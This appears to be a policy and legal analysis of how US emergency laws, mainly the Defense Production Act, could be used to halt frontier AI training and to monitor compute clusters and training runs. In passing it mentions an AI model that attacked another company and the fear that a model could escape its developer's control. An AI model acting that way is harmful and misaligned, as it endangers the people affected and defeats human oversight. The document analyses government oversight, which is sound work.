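Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one could face much larger penalties.

Congress placed an extra condition on control of civilian markets. The president may not use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace without making two findings:

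- The material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense".
- The government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs for the material without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the Act's wording requires them only for controlling the general distribution of a material. An order about how five developers use their own data centres arguably does not control the general distribution of anything, and a data centre is a facility rather than a material. Government lawyers could therefore argue that a halt aimed at a few companies needs no finding of scarcity, though a scheme to ration every advanced chip sold in the United States would almost certainly need one.

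### Whether the power can forbid training

Allocating a limited resource to one user denies it to another, so if officials can give the Army a month of data-centre time, they can take that month from a training run. The Commerce Department's regulations go further and expressly allow directives to stop or reduce production of an item.

The government has also used the power to prohibit activities. In October 1950, weeks after the Act became law, the National Production Authority, a Commerce Department agency, banned new construction of buildings for amusement or recreation to save materials. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to ban the export of certain masks and medical gloves without its approval.

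Both orders protected supplies that the country needed for something else, but in a halt the government would have no other use for most of the chips. It would regard the training itself as the danger, even if chips were plentiful. The Commerce Department's policy is to use allocation orders only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defense or would badly disrupt the economy. The department could rewrite that policy, but a court would probably ask why.

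Critics have already argued for reading the Act narrowly. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that Biden's AI reporting rules had nothing to do with the Act's traditional goals of boosting production, stockpiling and securing priority for government purchases. A ban on training would be even further from those goals, because it would deliberately reduce output.

Courts have become less willing to find sweeping powers in old or vague laws. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive branch a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on similar grounds. The government would reply that Congress wrote the Act to let presidents direct the economy. That is a good response to the claim that Title I contains no power to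 compel companies, but a weaker response to the claim that Congress never meant Title I to be used to close down a line of research.

A government would have a better chance if it combined a halt with a real defence need. AI models now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, so officials could plausibly conclude that defenders need more computing power than the market is giving them. They could set aside part of the largest data centres for that work, then rely on the Act's phrase "upon such conditions" to let developers keep the rest, provided developers did not use it for training above the limit.

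The set-aside in that scheme would be fairly easy to defend in court. The condition would be harder to defend, because a judge might see the defence work as a pretext, especially if the government left most of its reserved chips idle. A temporary order during an obvious emergency would have a reasonable chance of surviving, but an indefinite training ban based on the Act alone probably would not.

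### The gold mines of 1942

The United States once ordered a lawful industry to shut down to support the war economy. On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board, which ran American industry during the Second World War, issued Limitation Order L-208. It gave the operators of non-essential gold mines seven days to begin closing them and 60 days to stop digging new ore. The order exempted very small mines.

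The country was short of copper and other industrial metals, along with the machinery and skilled workers needed to mine them. Gold was of little use in the war. Closing the gold mines saved equipment and supplies, and the board hoped their workers would move to copper mines. It closed them by forbidding the operators to use any material, facility or equipment to break new ore. A halt could work in much the same way, by forbidding developers to use chips or data centres for training above a limit.

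L-208 came eight years before the Defense Production Act. It rested on the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which expired after the war. When defence needs would cause a shortage of materials or facilities, that law let the president allocate them "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he considered necessary. The Defense Production Act repeats that phrase almost exactly, so L-208 is a useful guide to what Congress may have understood by "allocate" in 1950.

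The two laws also differ in ways that matter for AI. The 1942 law required a shortage before the president could allocate anything, and the present Act is broader because it has no such general requirement. But the two findings that now protect civilian markets had no equivalent in 1942. The War Production Board also acted during a world war, when judges were reluctant to second-guess economic decisions.

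Several mine owners later sued for compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the owners argued that closing a mine was such a taking. They won in the Court of Claims, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton, writing for the majority, stressed that the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and had only wanted the owners to stop consuming resources that the war effort needed more. He regarded their losses as one of the many burdens that war places on citizens.

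Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He thought the order had effectively taken the mines while it was in force, and observed that it seemed to be the only wartime order that required a productive industry to shut down.

The decision would help a government that wanted to avoid paying AI companies for a halt. The government's position would be stronger in one way than it was in 1942, because a developer could still earn money from its chips by running existing models, whereas a closed gold mine earns nothing. But AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, which would weaken the government's position, whereas the gold was still in the ground when the board lifted the order in 1945. The Court also relied on the restriction being temporary and made in wartime. Since 1978 the justices have paid closer attention to how much a regulation costs an owner and whether it upsets reasonable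 investment plans, so developers facing an open-ended halt in peacetime would have a better case than the mine owners did.

The case is also less useful for predicting whether a judge would block the order, which is the first question that would come up because an AI company would go to court within days. The mine owners wanted money, and by 1958 their mines had been free to reopen for 13 years.

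### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted the military to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

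Rozenshtein argued that the legal answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product, and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favored the government.

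The Pentagon would have had a harder time making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards built into the model itself. The result would look much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government compel a company to make something it does not normally supply. The Commerce Department's regulations generally allow companies to refuse such orders. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if decisions about training count as expression, a question courts have not settled.

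James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has written much of the scholarship behind this analysis. He finds that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and describes its wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". But he points out that officials can sometimes get what they want just by having a power available. Bullock expected that the criminal penalties would lead a company facing a formal order to comply under protest. The company would then immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can sometimes happen within days.

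A company ordered to halt training would not have to make anything, so it could not raise these lawyers' main objection, that the government was demanding a product the company did not sell. It could still raise their other doubt, that the order was far from what Congress intended.

Hegseth did not carry out the threat, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. Amodei's refusal suggests that the Act is less intimidating in practice than its wording implies. Anthropic was willing to risk a Title I order over two contract conditions, and a developer with its next model at stake would have more reason to resist.

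The episode also left both parties on record opposing broad uses of the Act for AI. Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirements overreach, although those were far milder than what Hegseth threatened. Two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected to Hegseth's threat in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, arguing that Congress had passed the law to respond to emergencies and protect national security. Lawyers for an AI company could quote either party's objections against a halt, though Warren and Kim's description of the Act would leave room for one in a real emergency.

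Pentagon officials also considered using an emergency law to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia after he resigned, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The law did not let a president choose a company's managers, but one official thought it could force Nvidia to shift production, which sounds like Title I of the Defense Production Act. Such an order could slow AI development by steering new chips away from the largest training centres, but it would not affect the chips already in them.

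### Trump's view that existing law is enough

In September 2026 several AI industry leaders called for a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reports that he said the United States already had guardrails it could use to regulate and prosecute AI companies. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), he added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

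Four days later, Phillips (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that Trump had counted the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws among those guardrails. Experts responded that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models.

Trump was arguing against new rules, but a later president could quote him in support of a halt. Members of his party would find it awkward to insist that the Act has nothing to do with restraining AI after he had named it as a reason not to legislate. A judge would give his statement little weight, because a president cannot expand a statute by describing it broadly. The statement may even have made a halt harder to enforce, if it persuaded some members of Congress that they did not need to write a clearer law.

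### Agreements between companies

Section 708 of the Act offers a less coercive way to slow AI development. Competitors normally break antitrust law if they agree to produce less. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind privately agreed to delay their next models, customers or state attorneys general could sue them, and federal prosecutors might investigate. Section 708 protects companies that cooperate under a government-approved agreement to help provide for the national defense.

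An agreement takes effect only after several steps:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds a possible direct threat to national defense or to preparations for it.
2. Officials consult companies and other interested groups and help them draft an agreement. Government representatives attend the meetings, and the antitrust authorities can monitor them.
3. The responsible official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
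4. The attorney general, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

The agreement can then run for up to five years, and officials can renew it. A company that follows it has a defence against claims under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The company may also have a defence against a suit for breach of contract, if the breach happened mainly because it was carrying out the agreement during an emergency.

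The federal government has mostly used section 708 to increase supply. Shipping companies have agreed to provide vessels in wartime, and makers of medical equipment coordinated production during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2025 the Energy Department used it to bring together nuclear fuel companies. But an agreement under section 708 does not have to raise output. Developers could propose a shared limit on training compute, a minimum time between generations of models, or a joint pause when any of them found a specified danger in testing. If officials accepted that such an agreement protected critical infrastructure, it would fit the law's purpose better than a compulsory ban would fit Title I.

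The attorney general's finding would be the difficult step. Critics would accuse the largest companies of using safety to protect their lead, particularly if the agreement also bound smaller rivals through their suppliers. The government could partly answer this criticism by setting the limit high enough to affect only the leading companies and letting any developer join.

No company has to sign, and a signatory could generally withdraw. One well-funded holdout might be enough to bring everyone else back into the race. The legal protection also applies only in the United States, so European competition authorities could still object. Section 708 is therefore best suited to cases where the main developers already want to slow down but fear what their rivals or the courts will do. Their leaders' statements in September suggest that this may be closer to the truth than it was a year earlier.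 They would still need the cooperation of the president, who had just dismissed the idea.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress has renewed the Act's temporary powers at least 53 times since 1950, often for several years, but since late 2025 it has extended them only a few months at a time.

| Renewal | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act passed in 2018 | 30 September 2025, followed by a lapse until November |
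| Temporary funding law, November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Defence authorisation act, December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Temporary funding law, September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The latest extension of the Defense Production Act is a single sentence in a long spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The bill passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, and Trump signed it in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The extension is why the administration could still use the Act in October.

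In early December 2026 the Act was still in force, but its main powers were due to expire on Friday 11 December. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators had not agreed on a new spending bill. Lawmakers were also about to release the annual defence bill. Either bill could carry another extension. Congress passed the last extension by large majorities, so it will probably renew the Act again, though perhaps not on time.

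If Congress misses the deadline, the government will lose the power to issue new priority and allocation orders, start new Title III spending and demand information from companies. The Congressional Research Service lists four sections that do not expire. One bars presidents from using the Act to control wages or prices without Congress's approval. Another protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with an order under the Act. A third lets the government block certain foreign investments, and the fourth is section 708. A voluntary slowdown under section 708 would therefore remain legally possible during a lapse, but the government could not order one under Title I.

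A lapse could also end a halt that had already begun. The Act preserves contracts and similar commitments that the government made before the expiry date, but an order telling a company not to train is hard to describe as either. Developers might decide to comply for a few weeks while lobbying Congress not to renew the Act. In a closely divided Senate, blocking a renewal could be easier than winning a repeal, which is what companies need in most fights over regulation.

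The House bill H.R. 7688, *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. It dates from 25 February, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August it had no counterpart in the Senate. Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding H.R. 7688 to the annual defence bill.

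H.R. 7688 would also narrow Title I. The president can now use it whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense. The bill would limit its use to addressing formally declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would make quiet threats like Hegseth's less credible, because an official could not simply announce that the Pentagon needed a company's product. It would be less of an obstacle to a halt, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority, and a president prepared to stop the AI industry would presumably be prepared to declare an emergency. The declaration might even help in court by showing that the president had invoked the Act for an exceptional danger and not as routine regulation.

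The bill would create a committee of officials to study how AI, semiconductors and other emerging technologies affect national defense. It would not settle whether the allocation power covers a ban on training. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that allows or forbids using Title I to restrict the development of dangerous technology.

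## Knowing who is training what

An order to stop training would have to reach every company able to break it, and officials would have to check that those companies had obeyed. Both tasks require a list of the country's large computer clusters and a list of the training runs under way on them. The government has neither list, although it began gathering information for both in January 2024. Trump cancelled the instruction to gather it a year later.

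Officials would need both a list of computing clusters and companies' reports of their training runs, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. A cluster's location shows where a forbidden run could happen, but not whether one is happening, and a company's report covers only the runs it admits to. Officials could check the reports against the most computation each cluster could have done, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and the time available. If a company can document that 70% of that maximum went to serving customers, it could have used at most the other 30% for a hidden run.

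### Reporting under the Biden order

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information. Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report under that section.

- Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected both. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.
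- Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report where it was and how much computing power it had, even if they had no plans to train a model.

The order set thresholds that applied until the department chose its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered any cluster of machines in a single data centre that had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

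On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at a Stanford University event, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

At least some companies answered. When BIS proposed a permanent system that September (Federal Register, 2024), it referred to "companies that completed the survey" and excused them from repeating what they had already reported. BIS did not name them or say how many there were.

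The permanent system would have worked in four steps:

1. Every three months, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second, from the past quarter or planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.
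4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

The rule would have covered American companies' foreign branches, so a developer could not have escaped it just by running a data centre abroad, though a subsidiary incorporated in another country might have been exempt. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

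A training run can start and finish between quarterly notices. Suppose a company sent its notice on 15 April, decided a few days later to start a run on 1 May, and finished on 30 May. BIS would first hear of the run on 15 July, more than six weeks after it ended, and might not get detailed answers until mid-August. Most large runs take months to prepare, so the six-month forecast would usually reveal them. But a company trying to evade a halt would have good reason to decide late. To enforce a halt, a government would need notice before each run began and updates during it.

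### What became of the reports and the cloud checks

When Trump revoked the order, he removed the instruction behind the survey and one of the proposed rule's two stated legal authorities, leaving only the Defense Production Act. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, and BIS does not appear to have finalised it since. The 2024 survey answers would now be of little use because they describe an industry with a fraction of today's computing power.

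The stalled proposal to make cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs relies on emergency economic powers, not the Defense Production Act. Biden's order tried to close a loophole by making American providers cut off foreign resellers that did not report their own customers' large training runs. Resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses.

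| Measure | Did it ever operate? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | Yes, through the 2024 survey | Trump revoked the instruction in January 2025 |
| Quarterly reports to BIS | No | Apparently no final rule |
| Cloud reports on foreign customers' training runs | No | Stalled proposal; the instruction came from the revoked order |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | No | Stalled proposal; Trump's own 2021 order still supports it |

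A president could probably finish the identity checks without a new order, but the reports on training runs would need one. Neither would help much with a domestic halt. Because the underlying emergency concerns foreign hackers, none of these reports would cover an American developer that rented 100,000 chips in Ohio from an American cloud company. Section 705, by contrast, covers "any person", so officials could use it to make cloud companies report on their American customers too.

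### Restarting the reports under section 705

BIS still uses section 705 regularly. In November 2026 it joined the Pentagon in surveying about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D-printing military parts, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). An AI survey would go to far fewer companies.

The power is much broader than a questionnaire. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president question a company's staff under oath, inspect its "premises or property", and require it to keep records. The Biden administration used only the mildest part of this power. A later administration could in principle send inspectors into a data centre to count the chips and examine the logs of their use.

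Before an inquiry begins, someone with proper authority must define its scope and purpose, and officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition would be easy to meet, since no agency counts AI chips inside the United States. Wilfully refusing to comply carries the same maximum penalties as disobeying a Title I order. If a company ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt.

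A new survey could probably go out faster than the first one, because BIS has the old questions and knows most of the companies. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires agencies to get clearance for a new questionnaire, but in 2024 BIS planned to rely on a standing clearance for its industrial surveys. If that clearance is still valid, BIS could plausibly send the questions within a few weeks of a presidential order and have a first count within about two months. A permanent rule would take much longer. BIS took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose one, and the rule was still not final when Biden left office four months later.

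The legal risk is moderate. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) argues for the Mercatus Center that Biden stretched the Act. Mehra reads section 705 only as a way to carry out the rest of the statute, and sees the reports Biden required as preparation for regulating AI. AI was not in short supply, and many of the harms the order mentioned, such as discrimination and job losses, have little to do with defence. Mehra argues that a lawful order would need a concrete link to defence capabilities, a specific threat and measures tied to real defence needs, based on a federal appeals court decision about a different statute.

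But section 4.2 of Biden's order stated a narrower purpose than the passages Mehra criticises most. It aimed to ensure that reliable AI was available for national defense and to protect critical infrastructure. And in 2003 Congress added wording to section 705 that expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS relied on that wording in 2024, arguing that makers of aircraft, missiles and satellites increasingly use AI and that the government needed to know who could supply it. A count of clusters fits the wording especially well, because these surveys have always measured industrial capacity.

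The threat is also easier to identify than it was when Mehra wrote. The administration has since forced a model offline over its hacking abilities, and an OpenAI model has attacked another company. Mehra even expected courts to defer to Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Rozenshtein points out that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

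A survey designed to enforce a halt would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a general study of the industry. If a court ruled that Title I could not forbid training, officials could no longer justify the survey as a way to enforce a Title I order. They would have to defend it as an industry study, and a judge might ask why a study of supply needed weekly updates on particular training runs. It would therefore be safer to start the reports well before any halt, as part of a general industry study.

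If the Act expired, new demands under section 705 would also be open to dispute. Officials would cite the section, which gives the president its powers for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. A company could argue that the power had ended, because the Act's expiry clause also covers section 705. The Act does preserve prosecutions for offences committed before a lapse.

Section 705 forbids officials to publish or disclose companies' confidential answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense. Companies will answer more fully if they trust that their answers will stay confidential. But this restriction would complicate an international halt, because other governments would want to see the American figures.

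### What a threshold misses

The cluster threshold in Biden's order corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. No run uses all of that capacity, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

The two thresholds are therefore about a month apart for a cluster of this size. The table shows what happens when the chips, the number of sites or the kind of training changes. It uses the definitions in Biden's order and assumes 40% utilisation unless it gives another figure.

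| Set-up | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Would the owner report the cluster? | Would the developer report the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips in one data centre | 29 days | Yes | Yes, once past 10²⁶ |
| 40,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast | 29 days | Yes | Yes, once past 10²⁶ |
| 50,000 of the original chips | 58 days | No | Yes, once past 10²⁶ |
| Two data centres with 60,000 chips each, at 30% utilisation | 32 days | No | Yes, once past 10²⁶ |
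| 50,000 chips doing 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and then 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | 58 days, during the second stage | No | Only if both stages count together |

The order counted operations because a rule based on the number of chips would soon be out of date as chips got faster. But it did not specify the length of the numbers used in those operations. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50,000 H100s would reach the cluster threshold if 8-bit operations were counted, but only half of it if 16-bit operations were. BIS's export rules avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers.

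Splitting a cluster between sites would have been the easiest way to avoid reporting it. In the two-site example, each data centre has 60% of the computing power that would trigger a report. Moving data between the sites lowers utilisation, but the run still takes only three days longer than at one site with 100,000 chips. BIS seems to have noticed the problem. Its 2024 proposal dropped the words about a single data centre and instead covered clusters with links faster than 300 gigabits a second, which might have included neighbouring buildings on one fast network. Sites with slower connections could still have avoided reporting.

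Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with. After pretraining a model on a huge body of data, developers have it attempt many tasks, and software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Biden's order counted the computing power used to train a model, which can reasonably include both stages. BIS's proposal counted each "training run", so a developer could have called the stages separate runs and reported neither. A company could also download another developer's published model and do only the second stage.

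Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. A model answers customers through the same operation, so from outside this training looks much like ordinary business, and a company might argue that it isn't training at all. A halt would need a rule that counts all the computing used for a model and its predecessors, including the computing used to generate its training data. Inspectors would then need access to the developer's logs, because they couldn't tell from the building or its power supply whether the company was training a model.

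The thresholds have also become easier for the largest developers to reach. In 2024, BIS thought the limit of 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. OpenAI used roughly half of the 2025 total for research and training. If it had used all of that half for one run at 40% utilisation, it would have reached 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days. In practice, its chips are in many places and it runs many experiments at once.

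A halt could raise the limit, which would permit more capable models, or keep it and stop a great deal of research. A lower limit would also multiply the places to watch. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world has AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, enough for at most 200 clusters of 100,000. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the figure the European Union uses in its AI law, would take 10,000 of these chips 29 days, and the world could have up to 2,000 clusters of that size.

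Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Officials who counted only the leading developers' chips would miss most of the places where one of those developers, or a new rival, could rent capacity for a forbidden run. De Mooy regards a compute threshold as a screen for deciding where to look. To enforce a halt, officials would need to screen cloud companies and other large chip owners as well as AI labs.

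### What officials can see now

Without compulsory federal reports, officials have to piece together information that other people collect for other reasons.

| Source | What it shows | How late | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Buyers and quantities | Sellers know at once; officials usually learn when they ask | BIS for exports; sellers for domestic sales |
| Electricity and permit records | Sites, buildings, power supply and back-up generators | Often a year or more before a data centre opens | Anyone for public permits; utilities for customers' power use |
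| Securities filings | Spending on chips, leases and data centres | About six weeks after most quarters | Anyone, for companies that have to file |
| Voluntary disclosures | Test results and whatever else a developer chooses to share | Usually after most of the training | CAISI and the NSA; anyone, for published documents |
| Satellite images and outside estimates | Construction, and each developer's approximate computing power | Days to weeks for images; months for estimates | Anyone |
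| California's SB 53 | Safety policies, new models, risks from internal use and serious incidents | From 24 hours to about three months | Anyone for published documents; state officials for the rest |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety policies and serious incidents | 72 hours for incidents, from January 2027 | Anyone for published policies; state officials for incidents |

Electricity demand is the best early sign of a large training cluster. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent in 2025. At that rate, a cluster at the Biden threshold would draw about 110 megawatts, as much as almost 90,000 average American homes. The utility would know about a grid connection that large, and local officials will usually have seen plans for the building. But developers often apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, and the permits do not identify the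 chips, the eventual tenant or the planned computing work. No federal office combines these local records into a national list.

Outside researchers do some of this work by following construction in satellite images and estimating a site's power from the cooling equipment on and around its buildings. To link buildings to developers, they have to combine these estimates with company statements and news reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power each developer uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns because some developers rent most of their chips. Estimates of use are more helpful for enforcing a halt than estimates of ownership, but they are less certain. They also give only a total for each developer and don't identify individual training runs.

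Securities filings are good evidence of how much a cloud company is spending and what leases it has signed, because companies face serious penalties for misleading investors. The filings do not show what a tenant does with the chips, and private developers may not have to file at all.

Voluntary disclosures give the government its most direct view of the models. When Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article counts these five as all the major American labs, but leaves out Meta, which Epoch AI lists among the five largest AI developers by computing power. CAISI also learns little from a nearly finished model about the next training run, which may already have begun.

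### The state laws

California's SB 53 is the only law on the list that already makes developers report on models they have not released. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards the total, which closes the gap in BIS's proposal. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send summaries, normally every three months, to the state's Office of Emergency Services of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

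The emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government. It cannot pass on a list of clusters or training runs, because SB 53 does not require one. The law's protection for employees who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities might help more, since a secret run on 100,000 chips would involve many people and one of them might report it.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but its requirements are not scheduled to begin until 1 January 2027. It also does not create a register of training runs.

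Federal officials could lose even these reports. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws cannot cancel those laws by itself. The order prepares for lawsuits, threatens states' federal grants, and calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. Unlike a leaked draft, the final order did not criticise SB 53 by name, but Bullock still thought that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably become targets.

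The lawsuits look like the weakest of these threats. Bullock expects both laws to survive the argument that they burden interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales and made clear that such challenges generally fail unless a state discriminates against out-of-state interests. California and New York can also afford to lose some grants. A national standard would be a greater danger to the state reports, but it could improve on them if it required developers to disclose their computing clusters and training runs. The administration has shown no sign of wanting such a requirement.

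A president who needed a list of the large owners of AI chips quickly might do best to start with the companies that sell them. Nvidia and a few others supply most of the AI chips in American data centres, and they know what they shipped and to whom. By sending section 705 demands to those sellers, and to companies such as Google that design chips for their own use, officials could identify most large owners without relying on the developers they planned to restrain. They could then ask each owner where the chips were and who was renting them, and check the answers against the power supply at each site. Chips bought through intermediaries would take longer to trace. To find out what the chips were computing, officials would still need the developers' records and inspectors who knew how to read them.

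## Other emergency powers, constitutional limits and the bills in Congress

A president who wanted to stop a training run would probably consider three powers in addition to the Defense Production Act: emergency sanctions law, rules against risky foreign technology, and the authority to exclude a supplier from government contracts. The government uses all three regularly, but Congress wrote them to deal with foreign threats or government purchasing, so they are poorly suited to halting a domestic training run.

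### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the statute behind most US sanctions. A president can use it after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The emergency lasts a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it early by passing a resolution, which the president can veto.

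During the emergency, the president can block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The statute explicitly lets the president prohibit "use" of such property, which would cover using chips for training. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

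The foreign interest requirement is the weakest point. An American developer's chips and model weights usually belong to an American company. Government lawyers could point to foreign shareholders, lenders or customers, and courts have read "interest" broadly in terrorism cases. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity, reasoning that a foreigner could have an interest in property without legally owning it. But owning shares in a company does not normally give an investor an interest in its equipment. If it did, a president could use IEEPA to close almost any large American company, which a judge would hesitate to accept.

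The source of the threat could also be a problem if the government feared that an American model would escape its American developer's control, because that threat would be domestic. Foreign hackers who might steal a model's weights would easily qualify as a foreign threat.

Congress also put an exception in IEEPA for "information or informational materials". A president may not use the law to regulate or prohibit their import or export, directly or indirectly, in any format. The exception doesn't cover some material that other laws control for national security reasons. Trump first tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under IEEPA in August 2020. By the end of October, two federal judges had blocked the restrictions, largely because users' videos were informational materials.

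This exception would cause more trouble for an order to take a model offline than for an order to stop training, because a chatbot that answers foreign customers sends text abroad, while a training run in Texas need not export anything. Nobody has settled whether weights themselves are informational materials. The statute names CD-ROMs, and weights are also recorded data, but people use them to run a program and do not read them.

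The Treasury has already used IEEPA for one rule based on training compute, which since January 2025 has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That rule has an obvious foreign connection, and the law would be similarly useful for cutting off money to a developer that moved abroad to avoid a halt.

### Rules on foreign technology

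In 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' role in American communications and computing. Under that emergency the Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in technology or services from companies that China, Russia, Iran or a few other governments own, control or can direct. It must first find that the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk.

In June 2024 the department used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates in September. Existing customers could keep running the software without penalty, though it became less useful without updates.

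A similar order could keep Chinese AI services out of the American market, which would matter if a halt on American companies led their customers to switch to Chinese rivals. It would be less effective against Chinese models with published weights, because companies that had already downloaded them could run them on their own servers. Unlike antivirus software, an old model does not need weekly updates.

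The rules do not cover a model that an American company develops with American technology. The department could restrict any Chinese components it found in the company's data centre, which might delay construction, but the owner could replace them and continue. The process is also slow. The department normally gives a company an initial decision and 30 days to respond, and the Kaspersky case took more than two years.

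### The supply-chain-risk designation

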